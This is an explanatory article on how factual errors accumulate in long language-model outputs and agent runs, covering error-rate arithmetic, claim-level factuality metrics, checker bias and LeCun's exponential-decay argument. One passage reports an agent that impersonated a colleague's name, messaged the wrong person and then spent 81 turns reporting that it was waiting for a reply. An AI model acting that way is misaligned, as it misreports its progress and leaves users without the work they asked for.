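# How factual error accumulates over long-form generation and agent trajectories

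## What it means for errors to accumulate

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write long documents and, when connected to tools, carry out tasks that take hundreds of actions. They do both one small step at a time, and any step can be wrong. "Error accumulation" is a loose term for what happens to these mistakes as the text or task gets longer. Sometimes it means only that mistakes add up, like typing errors in a long manuscript, and sometimes it means that one mistake makes the next more likely. Models also correct some of their mistakes later on.

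### How a model writes and how an agent acts

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is called autoregressive generation.

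A model's context is the text it takes in at any moment, which includes the user's request and everything the model has produced so far. If the model gives the wrong birth year in the second sentence of a biography, that year becomes part of the input for the third sentence, where the model may use it to calculate the subject's age. The model can write a correction later, but the wrong year stays in the context along with the correction.

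An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The model receives its instructions and either answers the user or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The surrounding software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of decisions, actions and observations.

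An agent's mistake can persist in its context and in whatever the agent has changed outside it, such as a file. The context is less permanent. Once a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. This may remove an old mistake, but it may also keep a false conclusion and drop the evidence against it.

### Five quantities

Suppose an article makes 100 claims, each a short statement that a reader can check as true or false. Each claim counts as one step and has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others.

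Consider an article of 100 independent claims with a per-step error rate of 5%, meaning that the claim at each position has a 5% chance of being wrong. Because the claims are independent, the chance of an error just after another error is also 5%. The expected number of errors is 100 × 0.05 = 5. The error-free probability is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For n steps with error rate e, it is (1 − e)ⁿ, the formula behind a well-known pessimistic argument about language models. The probability that the whole task succeeds depends on how many errors are acceptable. It is about 0.6% if the article must be flawless and about 62% if an editor will accept up to five mistakes.

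Almost every article of this kind contains a mistake, then, and yet nothing gets worse along the way.

Errors may also cluster. If a claim is wrong half the time after a wrong claim but only 2.6% of the time after a right one, the overall error rate stays at 5% and the expected number of errors is still five. The probability of an error-free article rises to 6.8%, however, because the same number of errors falls into fewer articles. In the extreme case, which also averages five errors per article, 5% of articles are wrong in every claim and the other 95% have no errors.

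With propagation, by contrast, an earlier error raises the risk of later ones and nothing offsets the increase. If the error rate stays at 5% after a right claim but rises to 50% after a wrong one, the expected number of errors goes up to 9, and the per-step error rate climbs from 5% to about 9% within five claims. The probability of an error-free article doesn't change, because the higher rate applies only after an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the probability of completing a run without failure is a product of terms, which each depend only on the chance of failing at that step given no earlier failure.

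In the final case, errors are again independent, but later text corrects each wrong claim with a probability of 80%. The model still makes an average of five errors but leaves an average of only one uncorrected. The chance that it makes no errors is still 0.6%, while the chance that the finished article has no uncorrected errors is 37%.

| | Independent | Clustered | Propagating | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
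| Expected number of errors | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 made, 1 left |
| Per-step error rate | 5% | 5% | 5%, rising to 9% | 5% |
| Error-free probability | 0.6% | 6.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Chance of an error just after an error | 5% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Task success, if no mistake may remain | 0.6% | 6.8% | 0.6% | 37% |

At a given step error rate, positively correlated errors can make an error-free run more likely, as the clustered column shows. Two papers claim otherwise. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the independent calculation as an upper bound on success, on the grounds that positively correlated errors can only lower it. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) makes the stronger claim that positive correlation makes task failure exponentially worse at a given step error rate. But if each step fails 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in T steps cannot exceed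 T × 5%, however the failures are correlated. Both papers may be describing propagation, but propagation by itself does not change the error-free probability.

### Compounding, flat and self-correcting errors

Accumulation can be defined more clearly by how the per-step error rate depends on earlier mistakes. This means comparing the error rate at a given position in the output after a history that contains mistakes with the rate at the same position after a clean history. Errors compound if earlier mistakes make the next step more likely to fail, so that the rate climbs as mistakes accumulate. The error rate is flat if it is the same after either history and at every position. The process is self-correcting if later steps undo a mistake's effect, so that the rate returns to its clean-history level.

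*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports two of these patterns in one task. The model gets a list of words with a number attached to each, then one word per turn, and has to keep a running total. Errors compounded in models that answered directly. The larger the share of wrong totals the experimenters planted in the history, the more mistakes these models made at turn 100. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained.

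The number of errors counted depends on how a wrong step is defined. When a model keeps a running total, a mistake in turn 3 makes every later total wrong, even if every later addition is right. Sinha and colleagues therefore judge each update against the model's own previous total, so the mistake counts only once.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the self-correcting pattern with a small model that uses invented parameters. A run is clean, contaminated or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If contaminated runs cannot recover, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive, even though clean runs become contaminated at the same rate.

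The error rate can rise with position even if errors do not compound. The model may have used up what it knows well about the subject and moved on to what it knows less well (facts exhaustion), or it may handle long contexts worse than short ones.

Errors can tend to follow other errors without accumulating. Suppose half the articles in a batch cover familiar subjects, with 1% of claims wrong, and half cover obscure ones, with 9% wrong, and no error causes any other. The average error rate is 5%, but when the articles are pooled, the claim after a wrong claim is wrong 8.2% of the time, because a wrong claim is more likely to come from an article on an obscure subject.

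Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) face this difficulty in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They asked models five related questions in one request and found that the chance of a correct answer fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row. They interpreted this as errors cascading, but half of their 600 topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, which is close to the mixture just described.

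A prefix intervention, which edits the earlier part of an output and measures what follows, can separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of length. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, ran one on a task where the model translates a DNA sequence letter by letter using a fixed rule (A becomes T, C becomes G, and the reverse). In this task, an earlier mistake doesn't change the correct answer for later letters. They corrupted correct parts of the model's output, or fixed wrong ones, and had the model produce the next part again. Corrupting the earlier output lowered the accuracy of the next part by more than fixing it raised accuracy. Length also had an estimated effect of its own, but 95% of that drop in accuracy occurred within about the first 67 units of output. On this task, at least, earlier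 mistakes and length both reduce accuracy, but only the effect of earlier mistakes keeps growing as mistakes accumulate.

### Three comparisons that are easy to mix up

Studies of accumulation make different comparisons. Some compare early and late positions in a single output. When ul Islam and colleagues asked five questions in one request, accuracy was 51.3% for the first fact requested and 30.1% for the fifth. Other studies request short and long outputs and compare their factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) takes this approach and examines error propagation, long context and facts exhaustion as rival explanations. Studies of agents usually compare how many short and long tasks the agent completes.

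A fall in one of these does not imply a fall in another. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of error on each of ten familiar facts about a composer and a 15% chance on each of ten obscure ones. Asked for ten claims, it uses the familiar facts, and its expected precision is 95%. Asked for twenty, it uses all the facts, and its expected precision is 90%. If the longer text follows the composer's life in order, and familiar and obscure facts are evenly mixed, the expected error rate is 10% at every position. Precision is therefore lower for the longer request, even though accuracy does not decline over the course of the text.

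A model can also become less accurate over the course of each text without being less accurate in longer texts overall. For example, if it gets 5% of claims wrong in the first half of any text and 15% in the second half, its short and long texts both have 90% precision.

Task success can fall as tasks get longer even if accuracy per step stays constant. An agent that goes wrong on 1% of steps and never repairs its errors completes 90% of ten-step tasks but 37% of hundred-step tasks.

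In long fiction, whether errors accumulate can depend on whether we measure their count or their density, the number of errors per unit of length. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that contradictions "accumulate linearly" with the length of a story. A constant error rate would produce this linear growth in the count. *ConWriter* (2026) points out that a longer story can dilute a few mistakes, so density need not rise.

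*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) measured error density near the end of stories of different lengths. With the paper's own method and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, it fell from 5.80 in stories of 10,000 words to 5.31 in stories of 100,000. With a rival method and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it rose from 8.49 to 10.64. These figures leave out abandoned plot threads, because the researchers counted those across the whole story but divided by the length of only the final stretch, about 10,000 words. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the figure for abandoned threads nearly doubled, from 1.02 to 1.90, at least partly because of this mismatch.

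### Why some errors matter and others do not

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) strictly distinguishes an error, which happens at one step, from failure, which happens to the whole run, and the distinction is worth adopting. If only ten of the 100 claims in the example article matter to a reader's decision, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%, even though the article is almost never flawless. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about tokens. It estimates that roughly 5% to 10% of them really depend on distant context, and argues that reliability over long outputs depends on a few decision points.

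In agents, a mistake usually matters because later steps rely on it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs of agents that search the web and other sources to answer hard questions. They counted a guess as an error only if the agent went on to treat it as established rather than dropping it. Even by that standard, 36.9% of the successful runs contained errors.

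Wang and colleagues describe a run at the other end. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Those two early actions had settled the outcome, though nearly all of the later turns would have been reasonable if the message had reached Alex.

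The decisive error often occurs early in a run but becomes visible only later. Zhao and colleagues marked three moments in each of 1,184 failed runs of programming agents: the error that determined the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median steps for these moments were about 7, 12 and 16, respectively. The runs were labeled in hindsight, so the second moment does not show that recovery had become impossible.

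Repairing errors keeps them from accumulating only if the repair is thorough. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured errors and repairs separately for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On one benchmark of conversational agents, 96% of runs contained an error. The agent later recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps, and it fixed every error in about 14% of the runs that had any.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found that stronger models repaired errors much more often on computer and web tasks, recovering from 725 of 1,403 without help. One agent, looking up a flight, typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed a step later, and reopened the airline's site. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Easier tasks probably account for some of that gap. When agents repaired only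 some of their errors, they completed 18.0% of tasks, no better than when they repaired none.

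## Measuring factual error claim by claim

In the examples so far, we already knew which of the 100 claims were wrong. With real text, somebody has to find and check the claims, and researchers now leave most of this work to other language models, which also make mistakes. If a checker does worse on the later parts of a text, the writer will look less accurate there.

### From a text to a score

The usual procedure for measuring factual error first splits the text into claims, because a single sentence can contain both supported and unsupported ones. For example, if a model's biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions the film *The Devil's Advocate* and adds that Taylor Hackford directed it, the statement about the director is a separate claim. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted 4.4 claims per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported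 and unsupported claims.

The second step makes each claim self-contained. Nobody can check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film, so the program replaces "the film" with its title. The program then retrieves evidence, usually a Wikipedia article or a page of search results, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. Finally, the program combines the verdicts into a score. The simplest such score is factual precision.

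*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* uses the Flaherty example to show how a true claim can fail a factuality check. Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not say who directed the film, though the film's own page does, so a checker that reads only Flaherty's page will mark the claim as unsupported. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* that such methods test whether a claim agrees with the retrieved evidence, not whether it is true.

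### FActScore

FActScore defines support relative to a source that the user trusts. If a response makes n claims and the source supports S of them, its precision is

P = S / n

A model's FActScore is the share of claims in a response that the source supports, averaged over the prompts the model answers. Refusals don't count, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. The definition assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because they fit these assumptions reasonably well.

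In FActScore, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and paid annotators checked every claim, at about $4 per biography. On average, the annotators found support for 42.5% of the claims in a biography by OpenAI's InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web.

The annotators could also label a claim "irrelevant". In the biographies by InstructGPT and ChatGPT, these were mostly claims that depended on an earlier unsupported claim. The published percentages add up only if the denominator includes irrelevant claims, which means they lower the score just as false claims do. Without them, ChatGPT's score would rise from 58.3% to about 64.5%. Part of the measured error therefore comes from counting the consequences of earlier errors as further errors.

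Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which came within two percentage points of the human scores, but only when they picked the best judge for each system. The judge that was 0.4 points off for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI. The test is also lenient, because it compares only overall scores, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions can cancel out. A judge that tossed a coin for every claim would give each system about 50%, which is only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's human score. A judge can therefore get the overall score right and still be useless for locating errors in a text.

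### SAFE, VeriScore and F1@K

A model can get a high FActScore by writing very little. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) addressed this and introduced a prompt set called LongFact and a checker called SAFE. LongFact's 2,280 prompts, all written by GPT-4, cover 38 topics and ask for detailed answers about specific objects or broad concepts. SAFE splits each answer into claims, rewrites them to be self-contained, drops those it classifies as irrelevant, and checks the rest with Google searches, five per claim by default.

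Wei and colleagues combined precision with recall, which is normally the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. Nobody has a full list of the relevant facts about most subjects, so they used a target number of supported claims, K:

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) kept this formula but counted only claims about an event or state that a reader could verify. SAFE tries to check everything in a text, including statements such as "I am 1000% better". VeriScore's extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve words like "he" without a separate rewriting step. When three annotators compared the two methods' lists of claims, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments.

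The number of claims in a page of text depends heavily on the kind of text. Song and colleagues found 2.24 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's answers to LongFact prompts and 0.03 in its short stories. A finding about how error changes with length in words may therefore not hold when length is measured in claims.

VeriScore sets K separately for each kind of prompt, as the median number of claims that the tested models made. K was 32 for LongFact and 11 for ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary user requests. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes K as the median number of *supported* claims, which is lower. Under either definition, an answer's score depends on which other models were tested.

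### One answer at two lengths

Suppose a model answers the same question twice. The short answer makes 20 claims, of which 19 have support. The long answer repeats those 20 and adds 30 more, of which 23 have support.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 19 of 20 | 42 of 50 |
| Precision | 95% | 84% |
| Recall at K = 32 | 59% | 100% |
| F1@32 | 73% | 91% |
| Recall at K = 11 | 100% | 100% |
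| F1@11 | 97% | 91% |

The short answer has higher precision, but the long answer has a higher F1@32. Lowering K to 11 for the same two answers gives the short one the higher F1@K.

For an answer with at most K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S / (n + K). An extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. The short answer scores 73% at K = 32, so adding claims with a 37% chance of being right would raise its expected score. Above K supported claims, recall cannot rise, so only precision affects the score.

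Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favors longer outputs. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 on VeriScore and a later one 43.5, a drop they attribute to shorter answers (about 9 sentences on average, down from 16). OpenAI addresses a similar bias in its health tests by penalizing length. On HealthBench Professional, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7 (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

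F1@K is suited to finding which model gives the most useful long answer, but it is a poor choice for studying how errors accumulate because a rise in recall can hide a fall in precision. Precision by position, reported with the number of claims, is much easier to interpret.

### How well the checkers agree with people

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* compared FActScore and SAFE with its own checker, BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation). BAFE first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page does not support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to be self-contained and checks it with a single Google search. Three annotators with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth.

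| Checker | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 minutes |

FActScore's agreement with the annotators is low partly because it checks whether one Wikipedia page supports a claim, while the annotators could use anything they found online. BAFE did better than SAFE with fewer searches, and the paper suggests that SAFE's extra searches mostly returned duplicates and distracting material. Perfect agreement isn't a realistic target, since two people checking the same claims in Min and colleagues' study agreed on 88% to 96% of them.

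BAFE's second check can only change "unsupported" verdicts to "supported", so it can correct the verdict on a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't cover, but not on a false claim that passed the first check. The paper reports that precision is about four percentage points lower for longer biographies. This fall is smaller than the 10.7% of verdicts on which BAFE and the annotators disagreed. It can still be real if wrong verdicts are about as common in long texts as in short ones, but a single agreement rate doesn't show whether they are.

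### Which facts matter

All these scores treat a wrong birthplace and a wrong middle initial as equally serious. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, propose a recall measure that gives important facts more weight. Their method retrieves documents about the subject and extracts a list of reference facts. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the method computes

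importance = α × relevance + β × salience

where α and β set the balance between the two. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the reference facts.

Suppose α and β are both 1, and the list has two essential facts with top ratings and six minor ones rated 2 on both scales. The essential facts have an importance of 2 each and the minor ones 0.5. An answer that covers both essential facts and one minor fact has a plain recall of 3/8, or 38%, but a weighted recall of 4.5/7, or 64%.

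Jafari and colleagues tested six models and found that they covered the few most important facts fairly well but the whole list less well. The researchers also conclude that models do better on precision than on recall, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision.

Its precision figures show how much the evidence matters. GPT-4o-mini scored 13.3% on biographies, while the larger GPT-4o scored above 90% under BAFE. It is unlikely that 87% of the smaller model's claims were false. Unsupported claims far outnumbered contradicted ones for every model and dataset, so most of the "errors" were probably claims that the retrieved documents didn't address.

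### What the laboratories count

AI companies also publish factuality figures, but the unit varies. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used o3, an older OpenAI model, to list the claims in each answer to LongFact and FActScore prompts, check them on the web in batches of ten, and mark each one true, false or unsure. One chart in the card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, gives the share of claims that were wrong when the tested models had no web access. Another, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, covers prompts typical of real ChatGPT use and counts both claims and whole responses.

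The newest number comes from the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, in a row labeled only "Internal hallucination benchmark".

| Model | Prompts | Unit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking (2025) | LongFact, concepts | Claims | 1.1% |
| gpt-5-thinking (2025) | LongFact, objects | Claims | 1.4% |
| gpt-5-thinking (2025) | FActScore biographies | Claims | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking (2025) | Typical ChatGPT requests | Claims with a minor or major error | 4.5% |
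| gpt-5-thinking (2025) | Typical ChatGPT requests | Responses with at least one major error | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Internal benchmark | Not given in the table | 4.2% |

The biography figure is much lower than the roughly 42% of claims that counted against ChatGPT in 2023. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the method also changed. The 2023 annotators relied on Wikipedia, while o3 could search the whole web.

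The two figures for typical requests are close only by coincidence. The model made about 7.5 claims per response. If 4.5% of claims were wrong, independently of each other, about 29% of responses would contain an error. The published figure for responses is much lower, at least partly because it leaves out minor errors.

Error rates per response also rise with answer length, even if accuracy per claim stays the same, just as an agent with a constant error rate fails more often on longer tasks.

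OpenAI had people check a sample of its grader's verdicts on typical requests, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. From the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That may be right, but the 25% disagreement rate is several times larger than the error rates measured with the grader, so comparisons between models using the same grader are probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

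More recent system cards give less detail about absolute rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) counts both wrong claims and responses with any error on three sets of deliberately difficult prompts. It reports that error rates were roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant. The Astra card counts responses with any error on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, and checks whether the model repeats the flagged mistake.

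Astra's 4.2% figure calls for extra caution. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed the figure to 2% within hours of publishing it and later changed it back. OpenAI said it edited the page to give the best estimate of each model's performance. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card omitted the number of test items.

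### How measurement can create or hide a decline

Let p be the share of true claims at some point in a text, a the chance that the checker accepts a true claim, and b the chance that it accepts a false one. The measured precision at that point is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose that, throughout a text, 95% of a model's claims are true and the checker accepts 10% of the false ones. The text moves from well-documented facts to obscure ones, for which evidence is harder to find, so the checker accepts a shrinking share of the true claims.

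| Quarter of the text | True precision | True claims accepted | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 98% | 93.6% |
| Second | 95% | 94% | 89.8% |
| Third | 95% | 90% | 86.0% |
| Fourth | 95% | 86% | 82.2% |

The measured error rate nearly triples, from 6.4% to 17.8%, and all of the increase comes from the checker.

These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of them and contradicted only 2.8%. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive, and VeriScore counts these as unsupported. Min and colleagues give the example of a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities. His Wikipedia page doesn't mention this, so the claim counted as an error, though it may well be true. Details like this probably come late in a biography more often than nationality or profession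 does.

Min and colleagues found lower precision toward the end of biographies, and much lower precision for lesser-known people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Gaps in Wikipedia could account for some of both declines, although the gaps would have to be very large to explain a fall to 16%.

A checker can also hide a real decline in precision if it accepts more false claims later in the text. Suppose true precision falls from 95% to 80% and the checker accepts 98% of true claims throughout. If it accepts 10% of false claims at the start and 76% at the end, measured precision is 93.6% at both points. Some checkers are about that lenient. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims without any retrieved evidence, it put InstructGPT's precision at 82.1%, compared with 42.5% from human judges, so it must have accepted roughly 70% or more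 of the unsupported claims.

If the checker is equally reliable at every position, its errors can make a real decline look smaller but cannot create one. If it accepts 95% of true claims and 15% of false ones, a true fall of ten percentage points shows up as eight. To check whether reliability varies by position, researchers measuring a decline need to compare the checker's judgments with people's separately for early and late claims. The DNA task of Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv avoids the problem because a fixed rule gives the right answer at every position.

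Splitting sentences into claims can also count one mistake several times. From a single sentence about Longwood House, SAFE extracted the claims that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house were not a Napoleonic museum, the last three claims would all be wrong. An analyst looking for errors that lead to further errors would find a cluster, even though the model made only one mistake. If later sentences carry more detail, splitting can also inflate the error count toward the end of the text.

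A model may confuse two people with the same name halfway through a biography. Every later claim may then be wrong about the person the user asked for, even if it is true of the other one. If this confusion produces 20 false statements, it is reasonable to count them all when judging the text, but they are poor evidence that the model's grasp of the facts was getting steadily worse.

Dependent claims also make results look more certain than they are. Ten biographies with 40 claims each give 400 claims. If the claims were independent and 5% were wrong, the standard error of the measured error rate would be about 1.1 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same biography, the 400 claims carry about as much information as 82 independent ones, and the standard error rises to about 2.4 points. A gap of three points between a set of short biographies and a set of long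 ones could then easily be due to chance.

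## The argument that errors compound exponentially

The formula (1 − e)ⁿ is best known from Yann LeCun, former chief AI scientist at Meta's research lab. He used it in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), to argue that autoregressive language models are "doomed". The algebra is correct, but it is disputed whether real models meet its premises.

### From one token to a whole answer

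LeCun pictures all possible answers as a tree, in which each token is a choice of branch. A much smaller tree inside it contains the correct answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, it stays inside with probability 1 − e, and an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

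P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

To find the length at which an answer has an even chance of being correct, set this equal to 1/2 and take logarithms:

n = ln(1/2) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.693 / e

At an error rate of 1%, this half-length is 69 tokens, or two or three sentences. At 0.1%, it is 693 tokens, about a page. Each further half-length halves the chance of an error-free output again. To have an even chance of writing 100,000 tokens, roughly a novel, without an error, a model would need to make no more than about one error per 144,000 tokens.

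LeCun adds on his slide that the problem is not fixable "without a major redesign", which he describes in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The system would first form an abstract representation of its answer and improve it step by step, using a function that scores how well the answer fits the question. A simple decoder would then turn the result into text, one token at a time. LeCun objects only to deciding what to say token by token. In April 2026 he still held that AI needs a new approach, and Brown University (2026) reported his case for "world models", which predict the result of an action before the system takes it.

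LeCun calls this scoring function an energy-based model. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) explains that the approach is appealing because it scores a whole answer at once, so there is no series of commitments along which errors could accumulate. The drawback is that turning the scores into probabilities requires a sum over every possible sequence, which for ten tokens means the 10⁴⁷ sequences above. An ordinary language model only has to sum over its vocabulary, once per token.

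### A constant error rate

LeCun's formula assumes that the risk of a first error is the same at every position. If that risk falls quickly enough, the chance of an error-free answer never gets close to zero. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a hundredth of its value with each token, about 37% of answers stay error-free, however long they get. With a constant 1% risk, 0.004% of answers are error-free after 1,000 tokens.

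Arbuzov and colleagues believe that the risk of error falls for most tokens, because the accumulating text makes them easier to predict. But in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, the risk seems to have risen. Qwen3-32B, answering directly, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of still having made no mistakes dropped below 50% within 15 turns. A model that stayed 99% accurate would take 69 turns to fall that far. Earlier mistakes can't explain the difference, because this measure counts only runs that have had none. For Qwen3-32B, using the first turn's error rate in (1 − e)ⁿ would therefore have overestimated the chance of an error-free run.

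The error rate also varies from question to question. LeCun himself said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of people's questions well, but that the rest form a tail too long for any training set to cover. Suppose half of all questions have an error rate of 0.1% per token and the other half 1%. About 25% of 693-token answers would then be correct, but putting the average rate of 0.55% into the formula gives only 2%. Using a single average rate therefore exaggerates the decline across all questions, although LeCun's worry still applies to those in the tail.

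### The token as the unit

Most tokens carry very little risk. In the sentence "Bach died in Leipzig in 1750", a model that has written "Leip" will almost certainly finish the name of the city, but to get the year right it has to know a fact. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore split the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

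The estimate that about 9% of tokens are key tokens comes from research that compared how well a model predicts each token with a long context and with a short one. At that rate, a text of 1,000 tokens would have about 90 key tokens. If each of these has a 1% risk of error and the others have none, the text has a 40% chance of being correct, compared with 0.004% if every token has a 1% risk.

This is a large improvement, but the decay is still exponential if the share of key tokens stays at 9%. The half-length becomes 69 key tokens, or about 770 tokens of text. Arbuzov and colleagues get a slower decay by assuming that key tokens become rarer as a text grows. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Each row starts with 90 key tokens in the first 1,000 tokens, each with a 1% risk of error.

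| Growth in the number of key tokens | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 10,000 | Correct at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | Practically 0 |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| None after the first 90 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The evidence for slower growth is thin. Taken at face value, a 9% share means growth in proportion to length. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a method that compresses a model's context by 99% and loses less than 1.5% of accuracy, but that result concerns how much text a model needs to read, not how many risky choices it makes when writing. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark.

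On this view, even a book-length argument works within a limited body of knowledge, and so needs a limited number of critical decisions. This is plausible for an essay that keeps returning to the same few premises, but much less so for a biography, where twice as many claims usually require twice as many facts.

The low-risk tokens matter too, because there are many of them. If each of the 91,000 low-risk tokens in a 100,000-token text had a one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be about 40%.

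LeCun's reply to the idea that only a few tokens are difficult is that a language model uses the same amount of computation on every token. A hard question therefore gets no more computation per token than an easy one, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast. A model can partly get around this by writing out its reasoning first, because the extra tokens give it more computation before it answers.

The argument works equally well with claims or reasoning steps in place of tokens, provided their number grows with length and each carries a similar risk of error. Miranda thinks accuracy collapses because of a problem's depth, meaning how many steps build on one another, rather than the number of tokens. He bases this on a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues, which LeCun's slide also cites.

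### Independent errors

LeCun concedes that independence is "a very strong assumption", and wrote this next to the formula on one version of his slide, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, because a model's earlier output becomes part of its input. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that an error on an ordinary token usually has no consequences, while an error on a key token can change the subject. The model then writes fluent text that fits the error, so errors come in clusters.

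Clustering slows the exponential decay but doesn't stop it. In the earlier example, a claim that followed a correct one still had a 2.6% chance of being wrong, so the probability of an error-free article halved about every 26 claims instead of every 14. The decay would stop being exponential only if the risk of a first error kept shrinking toward zero as correct claims accumulated.

Arbuzov and colleagues also cite the success of majority voting. Researchers raised a model's accuracy by 17.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by having it solve each problem several times and taking the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that if errors compounded uniformly, more samples would only produce more failures. But majority voting can work even if every solution obeys LeCun's formula. If (1 − e)ⁿ gives each solution a 40% chance of being right, and the wrong solutions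 lead to many different answers, the right answer will usually be the most common one.

Fridman also objected in the interview that, since true statements are presumably common in the training data, there might be "a kind of gravitational pull towards the truth". LeCun answered that training can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. He said people have derailed models by adding a random string of characters to a prompt or by translating a few of its words into another language.

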